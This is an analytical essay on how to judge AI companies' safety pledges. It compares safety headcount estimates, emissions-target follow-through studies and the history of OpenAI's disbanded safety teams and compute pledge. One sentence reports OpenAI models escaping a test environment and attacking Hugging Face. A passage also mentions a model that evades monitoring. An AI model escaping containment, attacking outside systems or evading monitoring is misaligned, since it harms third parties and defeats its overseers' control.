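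Specialist job boards avoid some of these decisions by selecting relevant jobs themselves. In 2025 the careers organization 80,000 Hours reported in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that it had seen fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. But the board lists only jobs that its staff think could help reduce the largest risks, so a change in their standards could produce the same trend as a change in hiring. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* instead takes every listing directly from specialist safety organizations, and keeps Anthropic separate because most of its jobs are not safety work.

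A researcher could use Epoch AI's archive to publish two counts of job advertisements, a narrow one limited to alignment and similar research and a broad one that adds misuse prevention, model testing and safety policy. It would be better to classify each advertisement by the duties it lists than by its title. If both counts fell for a year under fixed definitions, that would be more convincing evidence than any single percentage.

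### How many people work on AI safety?

Estimates of current safety staff have the same problem. The three estimates below differ partly because they cover different groups of people.

| Source | Estimate | Who was included |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 15 at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind | Full-time equivalents in technical safety research |
| Zico Kolter's court testimony, 2026 | About 200 at OpenAI | Several teams, including alignment, model testing and policy |
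| Parmy Olson's column, March 2026 | About 373 at four labs | Full-time safety staff, with no published definition |

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at 604 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one. Its author estimated some of the numbers from the labs' research agendas and publications, because the labs do not publish staff lists by subject. This method can miss people who work on safety part of the time or whose work never becomes public.

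Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, gave the higher figure in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists some of the people Kolter included, such as those who build guardrails, write the rules for model behavior and carry out investigations. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the research once done by two disbanded teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Kolter has inside knowledge but also a reason to present the company's safety work favorably. The total also does not show how many people took over that research.

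Based on the March 2026 figure of 4,500 employees, 200 people would be about 4% of OpenAI's staff and 15 would be about 0.3%. The estimates are from different years, but the company is unlikely to have increased the same type of staff thirteenfold in that time. They probably differ mostly because they define the staff differently.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calls the column's staffing figures a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the 373 safety employees were 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat adds that the share differed widely between companies, with xAI reportedly having two or three safety employees, and that Olson did not disclose the counting method in the column. The figure supports the claim that safety staff were a small minority, but it is too rough to show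 a small rise or fall next year.

### Better measures of hiring

Filled jobs are worth more attention than vacancies. An outsider can check whether advertised positions led to new members by regularly comparing the names listed on a team's web page or papers. If a team advertises the same job for a year without growing, the listing is not evidence of expansion.

Tenure, the time people stay in their jobs, can reveal turnover that headcount doesn't show. Suppose two safety teams each have 20 members at the start and end of a year, but one has kept everyone while the other has replaced ten people. The second team has lost the experience of half its original members and may have had to abandon projects. Departures don't necessarily indicate a problem with the program, because a competitor may have offered more money. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely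 to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, but that finding covers engineers in general. A more useful way to predict whether a safety program will last is to compare how long its members stay with how long other researchers at the same company stay.

Seniority matters because a program needs someone who can win it money, computing power and a say in decisions. Job advertisements are a poor guide to seniority. Only 11 of the 69 vacancies in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* stated a minimum number of years of experience. It is more useful to record who leads the team, who that person reports to, and whether the company replaces a departing leader with someone of similar rank. Resignations, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic that Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*, are a reason to check again. Even a senior team can lose influence while its members stay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI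 researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were being "increasingly marginalized".

Raw counts can be misleading when a company is growing quickly. Intelligibberish gave Anthropic's staff as about 1,500 in March 2026, while the company's filing gave about 5,300 at the end of September. The first number may already have been out of date. The choice of total matters because a hypothetical safety group of 100 would be 6.7% of the smaller workforce but 1.9% of the larger one.

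The safety team's share of all employees is also a flawed measure, because it falls whenever the company hires more salespeople, even if safety research is unaffected. Its share of research and engineering staff is a better measure, because the company could assign those people to either safety or product work. The number of people on the team is still useful, because a team may be too small to do its work whatever its share.

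Staffing measures would be most informative when money is short. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so the company could expand its safety staff without taking people from other work. A company gives much stronger evidence that its safety program will survive a smaller budget if it keeps its safety researchers while cutting other research jobs.

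## What happens to public corporate pledges that nobody enforces?

Many companies have publicly promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a certain percentage by a certain year. Most of these targets are voluntary, as are most of the safety commitments AI companies have written. But emissions targets have a number and a deadline, so researchers can check what happened to them.

### The targets for 2020

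Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Their data came from CDP, a nonprofit that sends companies an annual emissions questionnaire. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from the electricity it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

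| Outcome | Companies | Share | What the company told CDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | Its last report on the target gave progress of 100% or the status "achieved" |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | It still reported on the target in 2021, with progress below 100% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | It last reported on the target before 2021, with progress below 100% |

An article in a trade publication, Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, swapped two of these figures, giving 88 successes and 633 failures.

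A target counted as having disappeared if, for example, a company announced it in 2016, reported progress in 2017 and 2018, and left it out of its answers from 2019 onward. This is the equivalent of a silent lapse in a program. Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP entirely, because they had probably stopped for unrelated business reasons. If some of them stopped to avoid reporting a failure, the true number of silent lapses is higher. The study also counted a company as a success if it achieved one target and another disappeared.

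### How many companies kept their promise?

The success rate depends on what happened at the 320 silent companies.

| Assumption about the silent companies | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All of them missed their targets | 61% |
| 63% of them missed | 72% |
| They did as well as the companies that reported | 88% |
| All of them met their targets | 92% |

Excluding the silent companies, the success rate was 88% (633 of 721). This rate applies to all the companies only if silence has nothing to do with failure, which is probably wrong. Jiang and colleagues looked at silent companies that had set absolute targets, which limit total emissions, and had disclosed their 2020 emissions. They compared those emissions with the targets and found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed. They could not do the same for intensity targets, which limit emissions relative to something else, such as sales.

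If the 63.2% failure rate applies to all 320 silent companies, about 202 of them missed their targets. Adding the 88 reported failures gives 290, so about 70% of all failures went unreported. Only 12% of the companies that reported an outcome had failed. Silence was therefore a strong warning sign, but more than a third of the silent companies had apparently cut their emissions enough to meet their targets.

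Some companies replace an old target with a more ambitious one and stop mentioning the first. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when that year arrived. The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045. The pandemic explains few of the cases in which targets disappeared, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

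Unreported outcomes also distort comparisons between industries. About 39% of energy companies' targets disappeared, the highest share of any industry, and the industry's success rate was among the lowest. But only two energy companies reported a failure, so the industry looks reliable if only reported failures are counted.

Targets disappeared more often in countries that required companies to publish environmental information or that put a price on carbon. Companies in those countries may have faced more pressure to succeed, which would make dropping a target more attractive than missing it. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that companies elsewhere may have reported successes less accurately.

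### Targets that change before the deadline

A company may keep reporting but no longer report on its original promise. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) built a database from the public documents of 2,986 US companies between 2000 and 2024. They found substantial omissions in CDP's data, which depend on whom CDP surveys and who chooses to answer.

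*Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of the companies in this database that had announced an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target's ambition, 15% raised it and 44% kept it the same. A company can revise its target more than once, so these figures do not show what share of companies weakened their promises.

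A count of how many companies still have a target can hide the fact that some have weakened it. In *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), Net Zero Tracker followed more than 4,000 governments and companies and found that 92% had kept the same or a similar target status since the previous year. But when it looked more closely at the 50 largest listed companies, it found more of them weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Some had kept a long-term goal but relaxed the interim milestones or described a commitment as an aspiration. Other companies postpone the final date. In 2025, according to Trellis, PepsiCo moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, and HSBC delayed its goal for its own operations by two decades.

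*Emission Impossible* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports a poll in which 55% of executives named capital allocation, cost or return on investment as a likely reason for their organization to adjust or delay its targets.

### Rewards for announcing, but few penalties for failing

Companies get more attention for making a promise than for its result. Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of 89 companies' original announcements. At the deadline, the media covered 48 successes, three failures and none of the pledges that had disappeared. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome, and all twelve had succeeded. The researchers found sustainability reports from 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, and 16 did so in plain words such as "missed".

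After announcing their targets, companies had higher environmental ratings from two agencies and better long-term media sentiment, a score of how favorable the news about them was. To test whether failure had the opposite effect, the researchers compared companies that missed their targets with those that met them, before and after the results came out. They found no significant difference in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. The pandemic, earlier news about progress and the difficulty of the targets did not explain this. The one exception was that one agency gave lower ratings to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

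The study covered only 88 failures, so it could have missed a small penalty. It also cannot show how investors and journalists would react if they knew about the failures, because most of them probably didn't. The companies themselves had admitted the three failures that made the news, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Headlines mentioned the missed targets at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, and over the following days their shares fell by 4.2% and 5.8% more than market movements would explain. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, since shares often move that much for other reasons. But if publicity causes the penalty, it falls on companies that admit a failure, which gives others a reason to stay silent.

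A company can therefore benefit from a target without doing the work needed to meet it. Companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with more companies making promises they did not intend to keep. Another explanation is that the companies with the best records set targets first.

Share prices seem to respond differently from the media and rating agencies. The first study found no significant reaction to the announcements, but it could test only 90 companies. A larger study by the same three researchers, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days. They fell further when an outside firm had checked the company's emissions data, which suggests investors expected credible promises to cost money.

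Investors may have been right, because the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their emissions relative to revenue. Jiang and colleagues compared companies that had announced targets with similar ones that had not, and found a significant reduction only among the third with the worst share price reactions. *Corporate Green Pledges*, a study of US companies, found that pledges raised share prices instead, but it also found sizable cuts in emissions afterwards. Announcements can therefore help somewhat in predicting what a company will do, even though the penalties for failure are weak.

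### Which companies made more progress?

Bolay, Bjørn and colleagues (2024), in *What drives companies' progress on their emission reduction targets?*, tested 120 possible explanations for why some companies make more progress than others. They started with 4,341 targets from the 2020 CDP questionnaire, but only 2,734 had complete data. They excluded 1,206 of these because the company's figures were inconsistent, for example when it gave CDP two different figures for its starting emissions, leaving 1,528 targets from 1,030 companies.

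They scored each target as follows:

progress = (share of the promised cut achieved) − (share of the time elapsed) + 1

A score of 1 means a company is exactly on schedule, and a company that has made 60% of its promised cut in 30% of the time scores 1.3. By this measure, companies had achieved or were on schedule for 55% of the targets, and were cutting emissions too slowly for another 15%. For the other 30%, emissions had risen since the base year, from which the company measures its cut.

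Nineteen of the 120 features had a statistically significant association with progress, and together they explained about 35% of the variation. The researchers repeated the analysis with five other statistical models to see which results held up. The table leaves out eight features for world regions and one for how companies break down their emissions by country.

| Feature | Progress | Other models that also selected it |
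|---|---|---|
| Company had already made more of the cut when it set the target | Better | All five |
| More years between the base year and the deadline | Better | All five |
| More years between the base year and the setting of the target | Worse | All five |
| Target is absolute, not an intensity target | Better | All five |
| Target requires a larger cut per year | Worse | All five |
| Company has more than one target | Better | At least one |
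| Board chair's pay depends partly on climate issues | Better | At least one |
| Company sees large financial opportunities in climate action | Better | At least one |
| Science Based Targets initiative, an outside body, approved the target | Better | None |
| Company is subject to a carbon tax or emissions trading | Worse | None |

The most significant feature is weak evidence of a company's commitment. Companies had already met nearly a fifth of the targets in the year they set them, perhaps because they had chosen a base year with unusually high emissions, so keeping those targets required no further work. Companies also made less progress on targets that required larger cuts, which likewise suggests that easier targets are more likely to be kept.

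Tying executives' pay to a pledge gives them a personal reason to keep it. The larger study of announcements also found a link between pay and follow-through. Among companies whose shares fell after the announcement, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals significantly reduced their emissions relative to revenue. Neither study proves that the pay caused the cuts, since a company that is serious about its target may be more likely both to tie pay to it and to cut emissions. Outside verification of emissions data was not among the 19 features.

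Bolay and colleagues' results may be too favorable because they could include only targets that companies were still reporting in 2020, not those that had already disappeared. In their sample, 45% of targets were behind. *Behind Schedule*, a 2023 study, found that 72% of companies were behind on their promised cuts, but the two studies covered different companies and measured progress differently.

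### How far this applies to AI safety pledges

Researchers can measure emissions in tonnes and compare them with a target on a fixed date. Most AI safety pledges, including those that companies made at the White House in 2023, have no number or deadline. An AI company can cut its safety research budget in half and still truthfully say it is "investing in safety research." OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power did have a number, but outsiders could not check whether the company kept it.

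The disappearances were also visible only because CDP had asked companies about the same targets every year. To notice when an AI company quietly drops a promise or revises a safety framework, an observer would have to save the original wording of each pledge and check it regularly.

A company can also meet an emissions target partly by luck. Aldy and colleagues point out that its emissions may fall because it sold a business or its local electricity supply became cleaner. A safety team's research, however, is unlikely to get done unless the company pays for it, so the success rates of 61% to 88% are probably too high to use as a base rate for safety pledges.

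Press attention may make AI companies' pledges less likely to disappear. Jiang and colleagues found that targets disappeared less often at companies whose emissions received more media coverage, and AI companies receive far more press attention than most of the companies in these studies. But attention is most useful when journalists have something to check. Even with emissions, where figures existed, the media reported only failures that companies had already admitted. Journalists covering a vague safety pledge have no such figures and may have to rely on people familiar with the work, as Kahn did with Superalignment.

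## What became of the safety teams that AI labs announced?

OpenAI has the best-documented record of announcing and closing AI safety teams. It disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment in early 2026. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, but the company denies this. Many members of these teams moved to other jobs at OpenAI, so what happened to their work depends partly on what they did in those jobs.

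### The Superalignment compute pledge

OpenAI promised less computing power for Superalignment than many readers thought. Over four years, it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already "secured to date", which excluded anything it secured later. In an October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) gave the cutoff as June 2023.

Commentators soon described the promise as larger than it was. Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the company would dedicate 20% of its compute resources to the team, but left out the words "to date". The headline of Kahn's article also refers to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, although the article explains the limit.

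Even the correct reading doesn't specify how much compute was due each year. The table shows what different readings would mean for an imaginary company that starts with 100 units of compute and doubles its total every year. The last three rows follow the possibilities that one of Kahn's sources listed.

| Reading of the pledge | Units due in the first year | Units due over four years |
|---|---|---|
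| 20% of all compute, including later additions (the common misreading) | 20 | 300 |
| 20% of the original compute, every year | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of the original compute in total, in equal yearly portions | 5 | 20 |
| The same total, with 1% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth | 1 | 20 |

OpenAI's announcement was also ambiguous about who would get the compute. Its opening mentions the new team and the 20% in the same sentence. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", meaning how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions, and says that many teams should contribute. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the pledge for safety efforts across the company and was still upholding it.

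The announcement supports only part of that claim. Other teams could use the compute, but only for work on superintelligence. The announcement described making current products such as ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work, so counting that work toward the 20% would broaden the original promise.

### What Superalignment received

According to Kahn's sources, the team got its compute from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when the company refused its requests, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Over four years, a team funded this way would have to secure its share again 16 times, regardless of what the company had announced.

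The OpenAI safety team actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. They were cited in a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said that most of this compute was on the oldest group of machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

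The 1–2% is a share of the company's total compute, while the promised 20% was a share of what it had by mid-2023. In the example above, 1–2% of the total would be one or two units in the first year, or two to four if the total had doubled. Either amount is less than the five units due under equal yearly portions, but would be on schedule under the last reading in the table, in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year. That year ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be keeping the pledge, more than two years after disbanding the team most closely associated with it.

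The team's leaders do not seem to have been told to expect such a schedule, and Murati's reported response makes that explanation less likely. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained about the lack of compute, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, the promise was already unsound when OpenAI made it. Leike also told the *New Yorker* that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". It would then have helped OpenAI keep researchers while the company paid for only a small part of the compute it had promised.

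Both articles rely heavily on anonymous sources. Some of the *New Yorker*'s four may also be among Kahn's half a dozen, so the reports may not be independent. Leike's complaint is stronger support because he made it publicly under his own name. When he resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute made it harder to pursue more ambitious ideas.

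Sutskever's position had also changed months before he resigned. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever took no part in directing the team after that month, and nobody else on it had enough influence to secure compute. Five sources said the compute shortage got worse after the boardroom dispute, while one said it had been there from the start. Outsiders who relied on the announcement would have thought OpenAI's chief scientist was still leading the team.

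*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the company and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. AGI usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team while these departures were under way, but some members who stayed were able to work on similar projects in other teams.

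Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days after dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to review the company's safeguards and advise the board. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, the committee's original members included five senior OpenAI specialists. By April 2025, two had left the company and another had moved to a different role.

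### AGI Readiness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how to prepare for the technology it was trying to build. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's task as developing policies to help both the company and society. The task was open-ended and had no public target comparable to Superalignment's 20%, so it is difficult to say how much of the promised work the team completed.

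Miles Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after six years and that the company was disbanding the team he led. In a message reproduced by The Obsolete Newsletter, he told colleagues that a group studying the economic effects of AI would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, the other staff would join various teams, and some projects would go to a new team called Mission Alignment.

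Brundage resigned because he wanted more freedom to publish and thought he would have more influence outside the company. He had also already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He did not present his resignation as a protest, and the company had offered to support his work. But he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, so the team closed before its job was finished.

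Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, described a less orderly transfer in court in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she left because she found none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

The work also became harder to follow after the transfer. In late 2024, an observer could reasonably have recorded the end of AGI Readiness as an absorption, since its people and projects were being reassigned. But less than a year and a half later, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, which had received some of those projects.

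### Mission Alignment

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, with Josh Achiam as its leader. Platformer reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and reassigned its staff. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments after Platformer's report, according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026).

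Whether this counts as the loss of a safety team depends on which description of the team one uses. Ropek quotes OpenAI's own description, which refers to AI systems that are safe, trustworthy and consistently aligned with human values. Platformer says the team promoted the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* says the team's job was to explain that mission to employees and the public, and to check that the company's internal operations were consistent with it.

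A team like that could influence safety without doing technical safety research, so its end is weak evidence that OpenAI was cutting such research. It is more relevant to whether anyone inside the company was responsible for comparing its conduct with its stated aims. OpenAI created a new role for Achiam, the team's leader, but his job was to study how the world would change in response to AI, which is a different task. He had left OpenAI by August 2026, so the new role did not provide lasting continuity either.

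### Preparedness before the dispute

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. *Frontier risk and preparedness* said the team would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from OpenAI's most advanced models. These risks included cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; highly personalized persuasion; and AI systems that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The team would also write and maintain a policy on testing for these risks and deciding what to do about them.

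OpenAI did much of what it had announced. It published the policy, now called the Preparedness Framework, and later revised it. The team also ran a competition for ideas about overlooked risks, received hundreds of entries, and gave ten winners $25,000 each in credits. Unlike the Superalignment team, it had tasks that OpenAI would need to repeat whenever it developed a more capable model.

The team's leadership was much less stable.

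| Period | Head of Preparedness | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | Apparently no permanent head | OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on AI that can improve itself |

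OpenAI did not publicly announce the first two changes. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that leaders had told staff about Mądry's move the week before. Candela's departure became public through a LinkedIn post, about three weeks after he had changed jobs. When Obsolete asked about it in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, handled all of its governance.

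OpenAI then filled the top job again, hiring Scandinaro from Anthropic for the $555,000 position. Altman warned that the job would be stressful, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new head would lead the technical strategy for the Preparedness Framework within a larger group called Safety Systems.

Scandinaro stayed in the role for about five months, so the high salary and the successful hire were poor predictors of how long the arrangement would last. He remained at OpenAI, so a count of safety staff who left the company would have missed the change.

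### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report but also quoted a company spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement had their own research leaders, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

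According to both accounts, people at OpenAI are still working on catastrophic risks, and separate senior staff are responsible for different kinds of risk. The *Financial Times* did not report that the company had stopped the work. Scandinaro no longer runs the Preparedness team, and OpenAI's statement did not name a new head.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI's preparedness team still exists and what changed in July. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had divided the team's responsibilities among existing groups. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) first repeated this, then apologized for inaccurate information and said it understood that only the team's head had changed. TNW reported that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

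OpenAI's 2025 statement offers a possible explanation. If the company had already spread the work across several teams by April 2025, it could have removed the overall head in July 2026 without changing much else. This would look like an ending to someone who thinks of a team as a group with its own leader, but a company that uses the name for a set of related jobs could see it as a change of management.

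Outsiders could record the case in at least three ways: as continuing, as absorbed in July 2026, or as largely absorbed by April 2025. The third is harder to support because OpenAI later hired a new head. To choose among them, an observer would need to know whether the risk specialists still shared a budget, met as a group and had someone below the head of safety who could make decisions for all of them.

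The report seemed especially serious because OpenAI had recently disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. But the company slowed development of its next model in August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so some process for acting on such risks was still working, though neither event shows who was making the decisions.

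### Departures and dismissals in 2026

The dispute followed a wider reorganization. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) said that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Heidecke's responsibilities had included testing for dangerous capabilities. Jain replaced him temporarily, and by August OpenAI was calling her its head of safety.

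David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also resigned that autumn after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that AI companies were not being careful enough and that OpenAI's pace of launches left too little room for care. His complaint was about the company's culture, which can change even if every team keeps its name. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

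In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to the company's oversight committees. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they acted within the company's norms and that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The letter gives only their side of the dispute.

After OpenAI closed Superalignment and other earlier safety teams, it recruited safety specialists and gave them substantial work, which is some of the best evidence that its safety research continued. Before joining, Mikita Balesni had worked on tests of whether models behave as intended, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Tomek Korbak had studied whether people can detect bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning,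 and all three had helped start an influential paper on that subject.

This was partly a different kind of research. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift toward testing models in development and away from theoretical methods for controlling future ones. Much of the work in the letter fits that description. OpenAI still had alignment researchers after Superalignment ended, so an observer would have needed to check what those researchers worked on, not just whether they or the team remained.

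Tech Brew recounts that when the *New Yorker* asked to speak with OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar disaster, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark suggests that OpenAI did not use the category, but it is weak evidence that nobody was doing the work.

### Should safety researchers have their own team?

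Some AI safety experts, like AI companies, see a benefit in spreading safety work across the organization. In May 2024, several told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research may have been a problem from the start, partly because it could create an us-versus-them dynamic. A researcher who works with a model's developers hears about problems earlier and can test a solution before the design is final.

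A separate team can also end up producing warnings that nobody acts on. TNW makes this argument for dividing up Preparedness, saying that a cyber specialist on the team building a model may be better placed to change it than a distant group that writes an assessment. Brockman similarly said the 2026 changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

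The main argument against embedding safety specialists in product teams is that they may report to someone whose success depends on launching the product. When a deadline approaches, that manager can move them to more urgent work or overrule their warnings. A separate team can at least disagree as a group, and outsiders know whom to ask about a decision. TNW adds that when a company divides risks by subject, nobody may be examining how those risks combine. For example, a model with fairly strong cyber skills may be much more dangerous if it can also evade monitoring.

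Superalignment's history complicates the argument that separate teams make responsibilities clear and protect resources. The team had its own name, famous leaders and a public promise of resources, but it couldn't get the compute it wanted because executives outside the team controlled the budget. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

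Whether safety work should be done by a separate team or within product teams probably depends on the work. A company needs the results of dangerous-capability tests to decide whether to release a model, so product teams have a reason to keep doing them, but also to do them quickly. Research on controlling systems that do not exist yet has no such deadline, so it is easier to postpone. Researchers who move to a product team may also find that nobody there needs this work, as Campbell's experience suggests. A separate team with a protected budget seems more valuable for this kind of research.

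The two arrangements can be combined. Specialists could work beside developers every day while a separate safety leader sets their pay, assigns their time and can stop a release. OpenAI describes risk leaders who all report to Jain, which could be a version of this. But Jain's part of the company now reports to the vice president in charge of research, so the risk leaders' independence depends on what happens when safety and research goals conflict.

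### How long do safety teams last?

Three of the OpenAI teams have start and end dates that are clear enough for a rough survival estimate. Superalignment lasted about 10 months, Mission Alignment about 17, and Preparedness about 33 if it ended in July 2026. AGI Readiness has no clear start date, so it is left out. The other three had a combined lifetime of 60 months:

monthly hazard = 3 endings ÷ 60 team-months = 5%

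If a new team's chance of ending stayed at 5% a month, it would have a 54% chance of lasting a year (0.95^12) and would be more likely than not to end within 14 months. The calculation includes only teams that reportedly ended, so this forecast may be too bleak.

OpenAI's Safety Systems group is an obvious omission from the sample. It existed by October 2023 and was still running in July 2026, despite changes in leadership. Adding those 33 months without an ending lowers the hazard from 5% to 3.2%. A fair sample would also include teams at other companies, such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The last row of the table adds five invented teams, each still running after 40 months, to show how much such teams could change the hazard. The final two columns show the results if OpenAI is right that Preparedness still exists.

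| Teams included | Team-months | Monthly hazard, 3 endings | Chance of lasting a year | Monthly hazard, 2 endings | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, Mission Alignment, Preparedness | 60 | 5.0% | 54% | 3.3% | 67% |
| The same, plus Safety Systems | 93 | 3.2% | 67% | 2.2% | 77% |
| The same, plus five invented teams | 293 | 1.0% | 88% | 0.7% | 92% |

The estimated chance that a team lasts a year ranges from 54% to 92%, depending on which teams are included and how one disputed case is classified. Dating the end of Preparedness to April 2025 would reduce the low estimate to 44%, because the original three teams would then have three endings in 45 months, a monthly hazard of 6.7%.

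Even if the 60 team-months were a random sample, three endings would be too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the monthly hazard would run from about 1% to 15%, which corresponds to a chance of lasting a year between 88% and 15%. The real uncertainty is greater because the teams were not independent. They belonged to one company under one chief executive, so a boardroom dispute or preparations to go public could affect several at once.

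The teams are also a hand-picked sample, drawn from press coverage, which is more likely to include teams that close. But Google and Meta have dispersed safety staff too, so including other companies would add both teams that ended and teams that survived, and the hazard could rise or fall.

To make a useful forecast, researchers would have to choose the teams before anyone knew what happened to them. They could list every safety team that the main AI companies had publicly named by the end of 2023, record each team's members and tasks, and check all the teams at the same intervals. They could count separately how often a team's name disappeared, its members left, and its work stopped. At OpenAI, those three rates would probably be very different.

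## How well have AI labs kept their written safety commitments?

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have people probe their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect the models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to help with major social problems. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and the White House set up no system to check whether they kept them.

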